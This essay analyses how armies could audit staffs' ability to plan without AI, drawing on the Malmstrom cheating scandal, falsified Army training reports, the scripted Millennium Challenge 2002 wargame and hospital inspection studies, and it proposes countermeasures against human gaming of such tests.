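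The best evidence of what the officers knew comes from a retest. Within about two days, the Air Force gave some 500 crew members across all three missile bases a test that it described as no-notice, and 95.5 per cent passed. Of the first 100 to finish, 97 per cent passed, which Air Force Global Strike Command reported as equal to the historical average. So cheating had probably not hidden widespread ignorance, but it had made the scores useless for finding the best officers, because much of the cheating involved scores between 90 and 100 per cent.

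The retest has its own weaknesses. The Air Force announced the scandal and the retest while many crews were still waiting to take it, so those crews had warning. The pass rate also does not show how many officers' scores fell from 100 to 92. The Air Force never established how far cheating had spread. Investigators asked crews at the other bases whether they knew of any, but Wilson indicated that they had searched no further because the evidence did not point anywhere else.

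Afterwards the Air Force made the monthly tests pass or fail and stopped recording scores. It also planned to put more weight on watching crews in simulators and in the field. Pass-or-fail grading made sense for an exam that almost everyone could pass, because few officers were near the pass mark. It might work badly for tests of planning without AI. If half of all staffs would fail, most would be near the pass mark, where the pressure is greatest.

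### Training that took place only on paper

Officers can also skip the task and report that they did it. In *Lying to Ourselves*, a US Army War College study, Wong and Gerras (2015) argue that Army officers routinely do this because they have more to do than time allows. They cite a 2002 War College study which found that company commanders had 297 days of required training to fit into 256 available days. Even a commander who did nothing else would have to leave about 14 per cent undone. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete every required task before deploying.

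Reporting the shortfall was seldom a real option, so people found ways to report compliance instead. One captain described nine-man squads that picked their "smartest dude" to take an online course nine times, once in each man's name. Another unit gathered its platoons around a radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and reported this as its quarterly training in preventing sexual assault. Pentagon officers who received such reports told Wong and Gerras they knew the data were wrong.

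Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, from captains at two Army posts to former brigade commanders. Many at first denied ever making a false report, and the admissions usually came after about 20 minutes. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the denials. The interviews show that false reporting was easy to find and widely accepted. They don't show how common it was, because the officers were not a random sample and Wong and Gerras don't report how many admitted to what. They also concede that what they describe may always have existed in large bureaucracies.

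Monthly one-day sessions of planning without AI would add twelve days a year to this load. A staff with no spare time might let the software draft the plan and then copy it out by hand, so the army would have to cancel something else to make room. It should also ask for evidence that is tedious to fake, such as the marked-up maps and hourly drafts, and send assessors unannounced to a few of the sessions.

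### A wargame whose ending the organisers wrote

In July and August 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million wargame that combined computer simulation with live forces. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* reports more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations. The command wanted to test a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations, in which American forces, the "Blue" side, would use superior information to defeat an enemy quickly.

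Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the enemy force. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report that stayed classified until 2024, he explains how Red avoided Blue's electronic eavesdropping. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers cleared aircraft for take-off with flashing lights instead of radio. Blue had issued an ultimatum with a deadline and was moving more ships into the Gulf, so Van Riper attacked first, with missiles, aircraft and ships together. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that Blue lost 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

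The controllers then ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they worked out the smallest loss that would let Blue carry on. More restrictions followed:

- For a time, Red could not start a fight at night, although Blue could.
- Red could not use chemical weapons, which were central to its strategy.
- From 29 July the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper.
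- Controllers told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them. If that failed, they would turn the defences off.
- When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, controllers had the defenders of two of them surrender.

Blue also fired 67 more ship-launched interceptors than the Navy could have owned by the scenario's date. Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained" and that nobody could use the game to assess the new way of fighting.

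General Kernan, who ran Joint Forces Command, defended the organisers in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing that September. He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. The command had its transport aircraft for only 36 hours and some of the ships only at certain times. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited, but the organisers could not. Nextgov (2002) reports that General Peter Pace, the second most senior officer in the US military, made a similar distinction, saying that organisers may tinker with an experiment, whereas an exercise involves more free play.

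Kernan also argued that the sinking of the fleet was partly an accident of the simulation. Peacetime shipping lanes had forced the real ships close to shore, and the computer placed the simulated fleet there too, where Red could see it. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, because the software kept firing at civilian traffic.

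These are good reasons for refloating the ships, because without a fleet thousands of people would have lost their training and the organisers could not have tried out the rest of their ideas. But they are much weaker reasons for trusting what happened next. Before the game, Kernan had publicly said that Red could win and promised "free play", a phrase he later regretted using. The command eventually conceded in its final report that the organisers had constrained Red to the point of scripting the outcome.

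Kernan sent forward only two of the four main concepts and said the others needed more work, which counts against the idea that the organisers had rigged the game to approve them all. But the command's earlier record was worse. In a 2001 game, according to War on the Rocks, controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of Red's buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The command then told Congress that the game had supported its concepts.

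Exercise directors often have to limit or restart an event, so an army needs a rule for what counts. A planning audit should score only what the staff achieved before anyone stepped in to help. Suppose the staff at the bridge is lost at hour ten and the director gives it a correct mission analysis. The staff can still learn a lot in the remaining 14 hours, but the auditors should record that work separately as aided.

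### Does surprise help?

The obvious way to prevent rehearsal is to stop announcing test dates. The US Air Force partly did this in August 2013, when a new instruction, *The Air Force Inspection System*, replaced its large readiness inspections with a rolling evaluation lasting about two years. Wings had usually known about the old inspections well in advance, and many had spent months preparing for them. Under the new system, each wing's commander inspects the wing continuously, outside inspectors check that work and visit at the end, and some inspections come with little or no notice. The aim was to narrow the gap between readiness for the mission and readiness for an inspection.

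A wing cannot easily keep up a rehearsed performance for two years. But the system relies more heavily on commanders to report their own failings, and Wong and Gerras give good reason to doubt that they will. The Air Force does not appear to have published a measure of whether the difference has shrunk.

Hospitals provide better evidence because researchers have studied the inspections themselves. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of 23 public hospitals in Denmark. Twelve received surprise inspections and eleven received announced ones, and inspectors checked all of them against 113 indicators from the national standards. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups, although they had expected surprise inspections to reveal more failings.

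A trial with 23 hospitals could easily miss a small effect. The hospitals had also agreed to take part, so even those in the surprise group presumably knew that a visit might come. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that surprise inspections find more. Surprise changes a score only if a few weeks of preparation would have raised it. A hospital can do little in a few weeks to improve how its departments hand over patients, but a planning staff can practise its whole method in that time, so advance notice probably matters more for a planning test than it did for the Danish hospitals.

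*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in the other weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions during inspections. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the unadjusted rates were 5.93 per cent during inspections and 6.41 per cent in the other weeks.

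Hospitals did not choose their inspection weeks, so the comparison is fairly convincing, although the adjusted result is only just statistically significant. The study could not establish what the staff did differently. They may have concentrated harder because somebody was watching.

The American inspections were already unannounced, and surprise did not prevent this effect. A no-notice planning test would likewise stop a staff from preparing for weeks, but not from trying unusually hard on the day. The extra effort matters less in an audit of unaided capacity, which measures how well a staff *can* plan, than in a test for reduced persistence. Officers who normally give up after an hour may keep going all night with an assessor present.

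### How to pass a planning test without the skill

A staff or its commander could score well in several ways that have little to do with planning ability. Each has a countermeasure with its own drawbacks.

| How a staff could pass | Countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| It crams for two weeks before the date | No notice | Interrupts real work |
| It copies from stored plans that AI wrote | An unseen problem that a stock plan would get wrong | Assessors must write and try out each problem |
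| It sends its best planners | Random choice of staff and of officers | May pick people at a bad time |
| It already knows the scenario | A new problem for each round | Scores are harder to compare between rounds |
| A friendly scorer passes it | Blind scoring by external assessors | Takes experienced officers from other jobs |
| Its commander hides failures to protect a career | Results kept apart from promotion | Less pressure to improve |

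A surprise test is hard to keep secret if assessors have to book rooms and arrange security passes. Drawing lots helps, because nobody can leak a date that has not been set. Suppose an army has 40 brigade staffs and draws two each month. Each staff then has a 5 per cent chance of a test in any month and about a 46 per cent chance over a year (1 − 0.95¹²). No staff can cram for a fortnight before every possible date. Staffs that have just taken the test should go back into the draw; otherwise they can safely stop practising until all the others have been tested.

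Commanders will ask for exemptions, and some will deserve them. A staff preparing to deploy next week should not lose a day to an audit. The auditors should publish the number of exemptions and test those staffs later, again without notice, to keep the weakest staffs from avoiding the audit by claiming to be too busy.

Auditors who confiscate files and issue a new mission can still miss a template that an officer has copied into a notebook or memorised. It is better to choose a problem that a stock plan would get wrong. If most stock plans for defending a bridge rely on the river as an obstacle, the auditors could set the test in a dry August, when the enemy can wade across. A staff that thinks about the ground will notice this, but one that fills in a template will probably defend the bridge and leave the riverbed open. Wong and Gerras describe a similar habit in Afghanistan and Iraq, where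 officers who had to write up every incident on slides began reusing old slides about similar incidents.

This kind of trap has to be fair. The order and the maps should contain enough information for the staff to spot it, and the auditors should first try the problem on a few experienced planners.

Choosing a brigade at random does little good if its commander can then choose who takes the test. Say a brigade has 12 planners whose scores average 60 and typically vary by 10 points either way. Four planners picked at random will average 60, but the best four will average about 70, so the commander can gain ten points without anyone learning anything. Some ships tried the same thing in the Navy's 2018 ship-handling checks. Auditors should pick names from the duty roster on the morning of the test and count anyone who is missing without a good reason.

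After the cheating at Malmstrom, auditors should assume that if they reuse a problem, officers will already have passed it on. They could instead give several staffs the same problem on the same day and then retire it. This needs more assessors at once, but it makes the day's scores directly comparable. To compare one year with the next, auditors could have the same scorers grade a sample of old plans mixed in with the new ones, though that would not show whether the new problem was harder.

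An external assessor may still go easy on a fellow officer, or may want the test to produce good news. Officers told Wong and Gerras that American units' ratings of partner forces often depended on how far the unit was into its tour. A colonel described rating a force lower on arrival and higher before leaving, which made the tour look like a success. Outside scorers have less reason to be lenient if they do not know which staff wrote a plan. The organisers can also check them by slipping in plans of known quality. If a scorer passes a plan that sends forty truckloads a day over a bridge with room for ten, the organisers should discount that scorer's other marks.

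External scoring would take a lot of officers' time. If 24 staffs a year each produced three options, and two officers each spent an hour on every option, the marking would take 144 hours. That is under four working weeks for one person, but the army would also have to find assessors to watch each 24-hour test, probably in shifts. Those people would otherwise be planning or teaching, and headquarters are usually least willing to lend the people who are best at judging plans.

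Keeping scores out of officers' personnel files, where they could affect promotion, is the most important countermeasure and probably the hardest to sustain. It reduces the motive to game the test, but a staff with nothing at stake may not try very hard, and a commander who faces no consequences for a bad result may not fix the problem. A reasonable compromise is to give each commander their own staff's results, give senior leaders only army-wide figures, and punish cheating but not low scores. A commander whose staff does badly could get extra time and trainers, then another random test.

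Senior leaders would be tempted to break this arrangement. A general choosing between two colonels will want to see their scores, and if even one general sees them, every colonel will hear about it. An outside body could hold the names, as a research institute does for a confidential survey. That would make it harder for the army to act quickly on a dangerously weak staff, so the rules should state in advance when the body must reveal a name. One such case would be a staff that is about to deploy and cannot produce a single usable option.

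### Measuring rehearsal

An army does not have to guess how much its staffs rehearse. It can run some tests with notice and some without, and compare the scores:

rehearsal gap = mean score with notice − mean score without notice.

The army should choose at random which staffs get advance notice, and both groups should face the same problem and the same scorers. If staffs with two weeks' warning average 72 and staffs with none average 58, an army that held only announced tests would overestimate its readiness for a sudden loss of AI by 14 points. With 20 staffs in each group and scores that typically vary by 15 points, a gap of less than about nine points could easily be due to chance.

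The missile force offers a rough example of how notice might raise scores. A week or two after the retest, inspectors visited the base at Minot, where staff knew an inspection was coming within 30 days. Of the 320 crew members they tested, 99 per cent passed, compared with 95.5 per cent for all crews in the retest. But the two groups may have taken different tests, and Minot's crews may have been better, so the difference cannot be attributed to notice alone.

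A gap of zero may mean that staffs don't rehearse, that rehearsal doesn't help (as was perhaps the case in the Danish hospitals), or that word of the secret test leaked. The gap also reflects only what staffs do after learning the date. If a lenient scorer adds ten points to every plan, or a commander sends the best four planners each time, both averages rise equally and the gap stays the same. The army would therefore need the other countermeasures as well.

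### When rehearsal builds skill

A commander might reasonably reply that rehearsal is good. If an upcoming test makes a staff spend two weeks planning by hand, the staff gets two weeks of training it would otherwise have skipped. An army worried about lost skill should perhaps announce more tests.

Preparing for a test is useful training when the only good way to prepare is to practise the task itself. A staff that expects an unseen problem mostly has to work through several operations by hand, and most of what it learns will be useful in a real emergency. But if the staff has seen the problem, it can memorise the answer, and the Malmstrom officers who received answers by text message had no need to study at all. Whether two weeks of preparation trains a staff or only lets it rehearse a performance therefore depends largely on how well the auditors protect the content of the test.

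The skill also has to last. An army could check this by testing both groups again three months later, on a new problem and without notice. Suppose the staffs that had notice the first time now average 66, and those that had none average 60. The first group's lead has fallen from 14 points to 6, so a little under half of what rehearsal added remains. If the lead had vanished, the two weeks would have improved only the first score. The auditors should also record how many of the original team are still there, because a staff can lose the skill when the officers who rehearsed leave.

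Even rehearsal that fades can be useful. When the Pentagon withdrew Claude, commanders had up to 180 days to remove it, which would have been plenty of time for a staff to practise planning by hand. For a loss like that, the relevant score is the one after two weeks' notice. But when an enemy cuts the network, or a commander stops trusting the AI at hour 16 of 24, the staff has to plan with whatever skill it has that day, and only the no-notice score fairly indicates how well it will do.
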